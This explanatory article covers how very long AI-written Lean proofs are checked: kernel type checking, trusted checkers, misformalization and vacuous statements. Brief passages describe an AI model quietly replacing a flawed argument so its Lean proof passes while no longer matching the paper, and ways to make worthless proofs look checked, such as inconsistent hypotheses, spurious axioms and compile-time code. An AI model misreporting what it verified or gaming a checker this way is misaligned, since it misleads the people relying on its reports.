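# Verifying a machine-generated mathematical proof that is too long for people to review

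## Formal proofs too long to read

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language with exact rules, so that a computer program can check every step. For decades people wrote such proofs slowly by hand. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs on the scale of a million lines, and no one can judge by reading whether a proof that long establishes its theorem.

Some AI-written proofs are short. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a July post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, describes a short proof and a very long one that reached him within about two weeks of each other.

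The short proof settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck in algebraic geometry. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck asked whether the same rule holds for finite group schemes, which are geometric objects that behave like groups. On 11 July a correspondent told Buzzard that Sol, an OpenAI model, had found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule, and sent a 12-page write-up. Buzzard replied that he was not going to read AI-written mathematics in ordinary prose and asked for a version in Lean, the language and software that AI systems used for most of their formal proofs that year. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line version from Anthropic's model Fable.

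He first scanned the file for anything that might harm his computer, since Lean is a programming language and a Lean file can delete things. Then he ran it on his laptop. In under five minutes, and without needing to follow the argument, he had confirmed that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Lean's standard mathematical library, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled, meaning Lean processed the whole file and accepted it.

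The long proof concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) describes it in lay terms as finding how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this unit distance conjecture, using a deep theorem of number theory that Golod and Shafarevich had proved in the 1960s. Within a week, a company called Logical Intelligence had formalized the new part in Lean. Its system proved only that Erdős's conjecture is false if the Golod–Shafarevich theorem holds.

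That left the theorem itself, whose proof takes more than 100 pages and draws on global class field theory, early twentieth-century work that nobody has managed to shorten much. In 2025 Buzzard had thought that formalizing it was a fantasy. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered Sol through the whole formalization, assuming nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, contains both the model's original proof and a version prepared for a benchmark. Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks. People took nine years to write the 2.3 million lines of Mathlib, the standard library Buzzard had relied on in the Grothendieck case.

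### What a proof is, and how people check one

A proof derives a statement from other statements that mathematicians already accept. These derivations start from axioms, which mathematicians agree to accept without proof. Definitions fix what the terms mean. A theorem is a statement with a proof, and a lemma is a theorem used mainly as a step towards proving another.

The sum of two even numbers is even, and the proof is short. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), and that is also twice a whole number. Most readers will accept this at once, although the proof takes the common factor 2 outside the bracket without naming the rule that allows it or deriving that rule from the axioms. Published proofs skip steps in the same way, but at a much higher level. An author leaves out what a specialist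 can supply and cites earlier papers for the rest.

A journal editor sends a submitted mathematics paper to one or more specialists, called referees. A referee reads for the plan of the argument, works through the steps that look risky, and mostly trusts the cited results. This catches many errors, but it depends on the referee's judgement of what looks risky and the author's judgement of what a specialist can fill in. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard complains about papers that assume results "known to the experts" and looks forward to learning exactly what those papers assume.

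In his July post, Buzzard describes asking two AI models for an exposition of the theory of finite group schemes in ordinary language. He read it carefully but missed that it misdescribed a standard construction. An AI formalization tool then flagged the false claim and gave an explicit counterexample. Errors of this kind also occur in AI-written research. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and later retracted three over a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but the three retracted papers did not.

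### A proof that a program can check

People or AI systems use a proof assistant to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks the proofs. Lean is one of several proof assistants. Leonardo de Moura built its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026), and mathematicians began using it later.

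Here is the claim about even numbers in Lean, with a definition, a statement and a proof.

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even when there is a natural number k such that n equals 2 times k. (`Prop` marks this as a proposition, which can be proved or refuted, and `∃` means "there is".) The theorem begins on the next line. Given natural numbers a and b, a proof `ha` that a is even, and a proof `hb` that b is even, it concludes that a + b is even. The statement ends at the second `:=`, and everything after it is the proof. `ha` gives a number k with a = 2k, and `hb` gives a number m with b = 2m. The number that makes a + b even is k + m, and `omega`, a Lean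 procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves that a + b = 2(k + m). If someone changes `k + m` in the last line to `k + m + 1`, Lean rejects the file.

The proof here follows the prose argument almost word for word, except that Lean also requires a justification for the arithmetic. To know what this file establishes, a person has to read only the definition and the statement, which take up three lines in all. The proof below them is also three lines, but if it were three million, a person would still need to read only the first three to know what the theorem means.

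Lean users keep a library, Mathlib, of definitions and lemmas that people have written and reviewed, so a new proof doesn't have to start from the axioms. What Mathlib already contained explains much of the difference in length between Buzzard's two cases. The Grothendieck counterexample needs Hopf algebras, algebraic structures that encode group schemes. Mathlib already defined them, so Buzzard could trust that the term in the file meant what mathematicians mean by it. Mathlib did not have global class field theory, so Sol had to build the parts that the unit distance proof needed.

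### How long the proofs have become

The counts below for the Grothendieck counterexample, the unit distance proof and Mathlib come from the July post. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives the count for the theorem that identifies the densest packing of equal spheres in 24-dimensional space, which Gauss, an AI system from the startup Math, Inc., helped to formalize. Buzzard, who compiled the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September, gives its length in his post on it. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The size of the formal proof is from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The largest count, from Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*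 (2026), is for the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups.

| Formal proof or library | Lines of Lean | Time to write | Before the formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck counterexample | 1,076 | 4 hours | A 12-page AI write-up |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | over 200,000 | 2 weeks | A human proof, long accepted |
| Unit distance counterexample | 1.2 million | 3 weeks | An AI proof that mathematicians had checked |
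| Mathlib (whole library) | 2.3 million | 9 years | Mostly textbook mathematics |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | over 13.4 million | 11 days | A human proof from the 1990s |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | months | No proof that people had checked |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 43.1 million | 24 days | A human proof of roughly 15,000 pages |

At five seconds a line, without pausing to think, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to read the unit distance proof, nearly twelve years to read the Riemann proof, and about thirty years to read the classification. These estimates cover only reading, since five seconds is rarely enough to check a line.

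A line count is a rough measure, since a line may hold a real idea or only a bracket. Anthropic puts the Fermat proof at about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Buzzard found the code of the unit distance proof "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", which suggests that a patient person could have written it in fewer lines. Length also doesn't track difficulty very well. The classification comes to nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original articles, and much of that must come from spelling out steps the articles omit. Still, no plausible trimming would make the larger proofs short enough for a referee to review.

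### Known theorems and new ones

The last column of the table matters more than the line counts. Formalizing a known theorem means translating a proof that people already had and had reasons to believe. Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere packing problem in dimension 8 in 2016 and, soon afterwards, in dimension 24 with collaborators. Mathematicians accepted the work quickly, and she received the Fields Medal for it in 2022. If the Lean version of the 24-dimensional proof turned out to be worthless, mathematicians would still have the reasons they had before to believe the theorem. Buzzard makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the human proof was right, and most number theorists were entirely sure, so the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" about the mathematics. He was excited by what it implied about the speed of formalization.

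A new theorem may have no such support. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as Lean code without a readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, partly because of extensive calculations, but that was not a reason to believe this particular proof. On the day of release, people could check the proof only by using the Lean files and the programs that check them.

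The two kinds of case overlap. The unit distance disproof was new mathematics written by a machine, but mathematicians with early access had gone through the argument and vouched for it before anyone began to formalize it. The Grothendieck counterexample had 12 pages that Buzzard declined to read, though someone else could have read them. A disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI posted on 4 December 2026, is mixed in a different way. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously to the sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. OpenAI gave two arguments against it. One uses objects called monopoles and has a Lean proof. The other has no Lean proof and follows a programme that Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is delighted by that argument,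 remarks half in jest that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and invites readers to help write one.

How much depends on a formal proof varies from case to case. A mistake in checking Fermat's Last Theorem would embarrass the people who ran the checks, but a mistake in checking the Riemann hypothesis would have led mathematicians to take an open problem for a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities spent the day after the release making sure this had not happened, and certified both the statement and the proof.

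Their certificate did not explain why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright, although the Lean proof assumes only the standard axioms. Someone can therefore be certain of the theorem and have little idea how the proof works. A flawless proof can also prove the wrong statement if a definition in the file does not mean what its name suggests.

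Anyone assessing a formal proof of this size therefore has three things to find out, each by different means: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the proof of that statement is valid, and whether anyone understands the proof.

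## What the type checker does, and why length does not weaken it

In Lean, a program called the type checker determines whether a purported proof establishes a given statement. It belongs to the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final decision on every proof. The type checker applies the same rules to Axiom's 43-million-line Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups as to the three-line proof about even numbers.

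### Statements as types

Programmers use types to catch mistakes. In a typical language, 7 has the type "number", "hello" has the type "text", and a function that counts the letters in a text has the type "text → number". If a program applies that function to 7, a type checker rejects the program before it runs.

Lean uses the same machinery for proofs. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking the type of an expression. Logicians call this idea propositions as types. In *Lean*, their notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain how the usual logical words fit into it. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "every number n has property P" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has P. A proof of "A and B" works like a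 pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. False statements are types too, but in a sound system no expression has such a type.

Lean writes `h : P` for "h has type P". When P is a statement, this means that h is a proof of P.

### One proof, rule by rule

For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order. Here is one way to write it in Lean.

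```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

From this code Lean builds a fully explicit expression, the proof term. In slightly simplified notation, it looks like this.

```
fun (A : Prop) (B : Prop) (h : And A B) =>
  And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)
```

The word `fun` introduces a function. This one takes two propositions A and B and a proof h of "A and B", and returns the expression on the second line. `And.left`, `And.right` and `And.intro` come from Lean's library, and the kernel has already stored their types. Given a proof of "a and b", `And.left` returns a proof of a and `And.right` returns a proof of b. `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b and returns a proof of "a and b".

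The kernel works out the type of the term piece by piece. It needs only four rules here, which ammkrn, in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives in full:

- **Variable:** a variable has the type that its function gave it.
- **Name:** a name from the library has the type on record.
- **Application:** a function may take an input only if the input has the type that the function requires.
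- **Function:** to find the type of a `fun` expression, confirm that its inputs have proper types, find the type of the body, and put the inputs back in front.

| Part of the term | What the kernel does | Type it finds |
|---|---|---|
| `A`, `B`, `h` | Confirms that `Prop` and `And A B` are types, then uses the variable rule | `Prop`, `Prop`, `And A B` |
| `And.right` | Looks up the name | for all a and b, `And a b → b` |
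| `And.right A B h` | Applies it to A and B, then checks that h has type `And A B` | `B` |
| `And.left A B h` | Does the same with `And.left` | `A` |
| `And.intro B A` | Looks up the name and puts B for a and A for b | `B → A → And B A` |
| The whole second line | Checks that the two inputs are proofs of B and of A, in that order | `And B A` |
| The whole term | Uses the function rule | for all A and B, `And A B → And B A` |

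Finally, the kernel compares the type it found with the type stated in the theorem. The two types match, so the kernel accepts the proof and records the name `and_swap` with its type.

If `And.left` and `And.right` had stayed in their original order, `And.intro B A` would have received a proof of A first, where it requires a proof of B. The application rule would then fail because A and B are different variables, regardless of what they mean, and the kernel would reject the term.

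A million-line proof is a long sequence of theorems like this one. When a later proof uses an earlier theorem such as `and_swap`, the kernel looks up the theorem's recorded type and doesn't go through its proof again.

### From written code to the proof term

People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. Lean's reference manual describes how a source file reaches the kernel. A parser turns the text into a tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, fills in what the author left implicit, and translates the result into Lean's much simpler core language. Along the way it runs the tactics, which are programs that build pieces of the proof term. `constructor` and `exact` are simple tactics, while `omega`, which did the arithmetic in the proof about even numbers, has to search for an argument. Freer and Subramanian wrote the swap theorem in three styles, with and without tactics,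 and all three gave the same proof term.

Most of the computing goes into producing the term. According to slides by Lean's developers (2024), the kernel accounted for only 4% of Mathlib's build time. Typeclass inference, which works out things like which kind of addition a plus sign refers to, took 45%.

This division of labour lets people use an unreliable AI system to write proofs. Suppose `omega` has a bug and builds a term for a false inequality. Somewhere in that term an input has the wrong type, so a correct kernel rejects the term. It also rejects the faulty terms from an AI system that misunderstands a lemma or tries ten thousand terms at random. Any term that a correct kernel accepts is a proof, however it was produced. Freer and Subramanian compare proof terms to certificates in cryptography, which may be hard to produce but are easy to check.

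The kernel doesn't catch every mistake the elaborator makes, because the elaborator translates the theorem's statement as well as its proof. A mistake in translating the proof at worst makes the kernel reject the term, but a mistake in translating the statement changes which theorem the kernel checks. A Lean file can also run arbitrary code while it compiles, and that code could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. For this reason, ammkrn recommends exporting the proof terms to a file and checking them with a separate program.

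### A small program with the last word

A proof assistant can be designed so that a small, independent program can check its proofs. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician whose system Automath pioneered computer proof checking in 1968. The proof may run to many megabytes, but the program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of rules. A mathematician or logician can therefore inspect the program, even if the proof is too long for anyone to review.

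Some proof assistants keep the trusted part small by using the LCF architecture, named after a system from the 1970s. Paulson (2022) discusses it as the main alternative in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. In an LCF-style system, only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, and every tactic has to go through them, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. Naskrecki points out in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that neither design is automatically sound, since an incorrect basic rule would break either one. A stored term has a practical advantage for a proof that nobody has read, because a sceptic can run a different checker on the file without relying on the software that produced it.

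The size of Lean's kernel depends on what one counts as part of it. Freer and Subramanian put the official C++ version at about 8,000 lines. van Doorn (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, guessed about 20,000 lines for the kernel inside Lean's own code and 6,000 to 8,000 for outside checkers that can handle Mathlib. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a much smaller system, built for computer security, in which everything that users must trust, including the logic itself, comes to less than 2,700 lines. Lean's kernel needs more code partly because it has to be fast. Even 20,000 lines is less than 1/800 of the length of the Riemann proof, and one inspection of the kernel serves for every proof it checks.

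### Checking by computation

In the swap example, the type the kernel found matched the stated type symbol for symbol. Usually the two types look different, and the kernel has to compute before comparing them. The proof about even numbers ends with a term whose type is "there is a k with a + b = 2 * k", while the theorem states `IsEven (a + b)`. The kernel replaces `IsEven` with its definition, which makes the two types the same.

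Expressions that become the same in this way are definitionally equal. For example, 2 + 2 is definitionally equal to 4. Lean defines addition on natural numbers by the equations a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The kernel can therefore rewrite 2 + 2 as (2 + 1) + 1, then as ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, and then replace 2 + 0 with 2 to get 4. No further proof is necessary. For large numbers the kernel uses ordinary fast arithmetic, so users have to trust that arithmetic code too.

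Most of the checker's work is making these comparisons. In *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, Carneiro (2024) describes the worst case as "galactically large", because unfolding every definition can make an expression enormous. Checkers avoid most of this work with shortcuts. They first check whether two expressions are identical or have already been found equal. If both expressions apply the same function, checkers compare the inputs before unfolding the function. They also treat any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so they don't have to compare the contents of two long proofs.

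The shortcuts sometimes miss an equality. In theory, no program can decide every case of Lean's type checking, so the kernel may refuse a valid proof. In a forum exchange between van Doorn and Buzzard (2019), van Doorn called such refusals incredibly rare, said he had never met one, and noted that people can always add detail to a proof to help the checker. Refusing a valid proof, or running out of time on one, is a nuisance, but it doesn't let a false theorem through.

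Some proofs rely on compiled code outside the kernel to do a calculation. Freer and Subramanian report that this can be 10,000 times faster, but users must then also trust Lean's compiler. Lean records the result as an extra axiom, which anyone who lists the axioms will see.

### Why length does no harm

Suppose that three things hold:

- The axioms are true.
- Every rule preserves truth, so that applying it to true statements gives only true statements.
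- The program applies the rules correctly.

If the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and the program applies them correctly, then every theorem it accepts is true, however long its proof. This follows by induction. At the start, the program has recorded only axioms, which are true. At each later step, it applies a rule to results it has already established, and if those are true, so is the new result. Everything it has established is therefore still true even after ten billion steps.

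In a long chain of ordinary reasoning, doubts add up. If each step is only 99.99% certain, little certainty may be left after ten thousand steps. The induction avoids this because each step preserves truth without exception. Carneiro uses the same form of argument to prove basic facts about Lean's typing rules, with one induction over the declarations made so far and another over the steps within each.

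All the doubt about a long proof therefore falls on the three assumptions.

Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three axioms, which Freer and Subramanian explain, and few mathematicians would question them. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second lets Lean make objects equal when a mathematician decides to treat them as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. The third allows one to choose a member of any nonempty collection without specifying which.

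The rules have mathematical support, though it is incomplete. In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent (it can't prove a contradiction), provided that standard set theory stays consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. Consistency is slightly weaker than truth, but an inconsistent system would be worthless because it could prove everything. Lean has since gained features that the thesis doesn't directly cover. Carneiro also found a mistake in one of the thesis's technical lemmas and now lists some of its theorems as conjectures, but the consistency result still holds because it has a proof that doesn't use them. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own soundness unconditionally, so some trust in the logic will always be necessary.

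The assumption about the program is the weakest. People have found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. For important results, they also run independently written checkers. Carneiro has proved the main body of the Lean4Lean checker correct, but the parts that handle inductive types (types such as the natural numbers, built up from basic cases) and that add new declarations to the record are unfinished. The computer must also work properly. A random hardware error is the only kind of fault that becomes more likely with every step, and rerunning the check on another machine removes most of that risk.

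### The risk page by page

Human review of a long proof is much more exposed to length. Suppose, purely for illustration, that referees miss one fatal error per 1,000 pages on average, and that errors on different pages are independent. The chance that a proof of n pages has no such error is then

0.999ⁿ.

This comes to about 0.88 for 129 pages, the combined length of the two 1995 papers that completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For 10,000 pages it is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Reviewers good enough for an ordinary paper would almost certainly miss a fatal error somewhere in a proof that long.

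In practice the situation is better, because mathematicians keep using important theorems and often find and repair the errors in their proofs. Still, Barendregt and Wiedijk write that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which they put at 10,000 pages, relied on some "well-known" results that turned out not to be valid, and that specialists had to work on improving it afterwards.

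A checker's errors follow a different pattern because the same program checks every line. If it applies all the rules correctly on page 1, it also does so on page 10,000. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the kernel contains a soundness bug. For such a bug to let a particular false proof through, the bug must exist and the proof must trigger it. The chance of both is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the proof is. A longer proof has more chances to trigger the bug, which raises the risk towards that limit but never past it. An AI system that keeps trying until something passes can also raise the risk towards the limit, even with a short proof.

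The drawback is that a bug in the kernel puts every proof it has accepted in doubt, whereas a careless referee affects only one paper. But once someone fixes the bug, the kernel can recheck all the old proofs, which takes about half an hour for Mathlib.

### What does grow with length

Longer proofs take more time and memory to check. On Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, the page *Checker "official"* lists results for Lean's official kernel. The kernel checks Lean's most basic definitions in 0.38 seconds, using about 100 megabytes of memory, and all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, using 9.9 gigabytes. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines of source code, but in fully explicit form its exported proof terms and definitions fill 112.1 million lines and 5.9 gigabytes, according to the site's *Test "mathlib"* page. The fastest checker on that page checks them in 63 seconds.

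Longer proofs also tend to use more of the kernel's features, including ones that earlier proofs hardly used, and this can matter more than size. A checker that has handled a very large library may still fail on something unfamiliar. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch that accepts all of Mathlib but doesn't complete a test named navier-stokes-euler, which the official kernel checks in a third of the time it takes to check Mathlib. Checkers can also have built-in limits. Lean4Lean, for instance, allows certain calls to nest at most 1,000 deep, which is enough for Mathlib, but a proof that needed more would produce an error.

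These are mostly practical problems. If a check runs out of time or memory, the proof remains unchecked until someone finds a larger computer or a more efficient checker. Only the use of unfamiliar features also affects soundness, because a bug is most likely to survive in code that few proofs have used.

### What acceptance certifies

When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has checked that the proof term has the stated type, given the definitions and axioms in use. Lean's reference manual describes this as accepting a proof that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and everything it imports.

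The axioms are part of the certificate because the kernel, as ammkrn explains, checks only that an axiom is a properly formed statement, not that it is true. Someone could declare "0 = 1" as an axiom and derive the Riemann hypothesis from it in a few lines, and a correct kernel would accept the result. Lean's placeholder `sorry` works in much the same way, by bringing in an axiom that supplies whatever proof is missing.

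The definitions matter just as much. Suppose the file about even numbers had defined n as even when there is a k such that n = k, instead of n = 2k. Every number would then count as even. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even would still have a valid proof, and the kernel would correctly accept it, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

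## Checking that the right statement was proved

The type checker checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches the theorem a mathematician had in mind, because it has no other record of the theorem. This is why it accepted the broken definition of "even". Researchers call a formal statement faithful when it means what the mathematician intended, and a misformalization when it doesn't. In a discussion Rute (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Boris Alexeev, who later steered the unit distance formalization, called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

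AI systems can help with the comparison and now find mistakes that experts miss. People still have to decide what the theorem was supposed to say, and the published text doesn't always make that clear. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in that journal. In seven of the papers, the printed theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 but the probability is positive, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A specialist assumes this without noticing, but a word-for-word translation into Lean would be false. In other papers, the team couldn't tell which meaning of "Fourier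 transform" or "solution" was intended. When the intended statement was unclear, they asked the paper's authors.

### Statements that are false, and statements that are too easy

In his November post on Xena, Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. With the variables in a slightly different order, it is

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
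```

Here `∀` means "for all" and `ℕ` is the type of natural numbers. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean still accepts the definition because a definition can express a false proposition. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the mistake. Requiring only c to be positive would not be enough, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

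An error can also make a statement too easy. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* start from the fact that every prime greater than 2 is odd and give an example along these lines:

```
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (h4 : p = 4) (hp : Nat.Prime p) :
    Odd p := by
  subst h4
  norm_num at hp
```

The theorem assumes that p equals 4 and that p is prime. These hypotheses contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so logicians call the theorem vacuous. The proof substitutes 4 for p and uses Lean to compute that 4 is not prime. A correct kernel accepts this proof, and would also accept a proof from the same hypotheses that p is even or that p is a million.

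A reader will spot `p = 4` at once in this example, but in a large project the contradiction may be spread over several definitions. It may also be outside the theorem, because Lean lets an author declare hypotheses once for a whole part of a file. Rute mentions inconsistent declarations placed before a theorem as a simple way to make a worthless proof look believable. A good defence is to ask for one object, constructed in Lean, that satisfies every hypothesis.

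A formal statement can be too easy to prove without being vacuous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K attains its maximum, meaning that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Swapping the two quantifiers gives the statement that for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function because x can be y. Omitting the requirement that K is nonempty makes the theorem false. All three statements pass the type check.

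An error that makes a statement false is eventually noticed because nobody can prove the statement, but an error that makes it easier to prove causes no such failure. Anyone reading the statement of an accepted proof should therefore look mainly for extra hypotheses, weakened conclusions, and definitions that cover too much or too little.

### How much there is to read

However long a proof is, the time it takes to check its statement depends only on the definitions the statement uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to a library that people have reviewed.

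The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and needs only addition, powers and the natural numbers. A mathematician who knows Lean can check that the statement is right in a minute, although Anthropic's proof has over 13.4 million lines. Mathlib includes checked statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidance for people who think they have proved something in Lean.

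The Hodge conjecture, a problem about which features of a geometric shape come from simpler shapes inside it, is much harder to state. In November 2026 Buzzard described a proposed formal statement that relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet have some of the concepts involved. That code does not include a proof of the conjecture, yet it is about ten times as long as the whole Lean file for the Grothendieck counterexample.

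Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires a definition of every group on its list. According to Axiom, that list has eighteen infinite families (the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, and sixteen families called groups of Lie type) and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. The statement that Axiom proved is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, in a file that imports over 900 other files totaling more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard estimates that only about 5,600 of these lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means.

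Those definitions take up 5,600 lines, compared with 43.1 million lines of proof. At five seconds a line, a person could read the definitions in about eight hours. Checking them would take far longer, because a single wrong entry in the permutations or matrices that define a group can produce a different group, and nobody can see that by reading. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's sporadic groups carefully.

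Most research theorems fall between Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in how hard they are to state. Browning and colleagues graded the main theorems of 207 *Annals* papers by how hard they would be to state in Lean. Only 40 could be stated directly with definitions already in Mathlib, and for 30 others, writing the definitions would be a major research project. Benchmark designers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing topics with simple definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, uses conjectures about integer sequences partly for this reason.

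### When the code belongs to a different theorem

The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 reported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

Paper 194, for example, announces a proof, in all dimensions and characteristics, of Lech's conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the full conjecture still depends on the written argument. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result already, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the full conjecture.

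OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. On the day of his post, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out another likely case on Mastodon, the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet worked through the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

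The main theorem can also be right while the rest of the paper differs from the code. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean code also bounds the pressure with a different inequality, proved by a different method. They argue that the Lean proof establishes the final theorem but doesn't verify the written argument. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

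They show how this can happen with a much smaller example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, based on the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Because the theorem was true, the model could pass Lean's check by replacing the faulty argument with a correct one.

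For anyone who wants to cite a lemma from such a paper, the lemma needs its own Lean statement, and someone has to compare that statement with the lemma as written in the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that matches each definition, lemma and theorem of a paper with candidate Lean statements, so that readers can see which items have a formal counterpart.

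### A procedure

A person who wants to know what an accepted proof establishes can proceed as follows.

1. Isolate the statement. Put the main theorem in a file of its own, with `sorry` for the proof, and have Lean print it in full, including any hypotheses declared earlier and with special notation switched off. Lean users can redefine even the natural numbers or addition, as the Lean community's guidance warns, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem may be about something else.
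2. List every definition that the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. Lemmas that appear only in the proof can stay off the list.
3. Mark the definitions that come from a reviewed library such as Mathlib. For these, it is enough to check that they are the right ones for the theorem and to learn their conventions.
4. Test the remaining definitions by proving known facts about them and by proving that known non-examples fail to satisfy them.
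5. Compare the statement with a version that someone else wrote separately.

Even in a reviewed library, conventions can make a formal statement differ from the theorem it was meant to express. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 to 0 and the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI-written statement that is false because of the matrix convention. The textbook theorem was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, with the unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the stated conditions, because the zero matrix is its own inverse there, but the set does not contain the identity.

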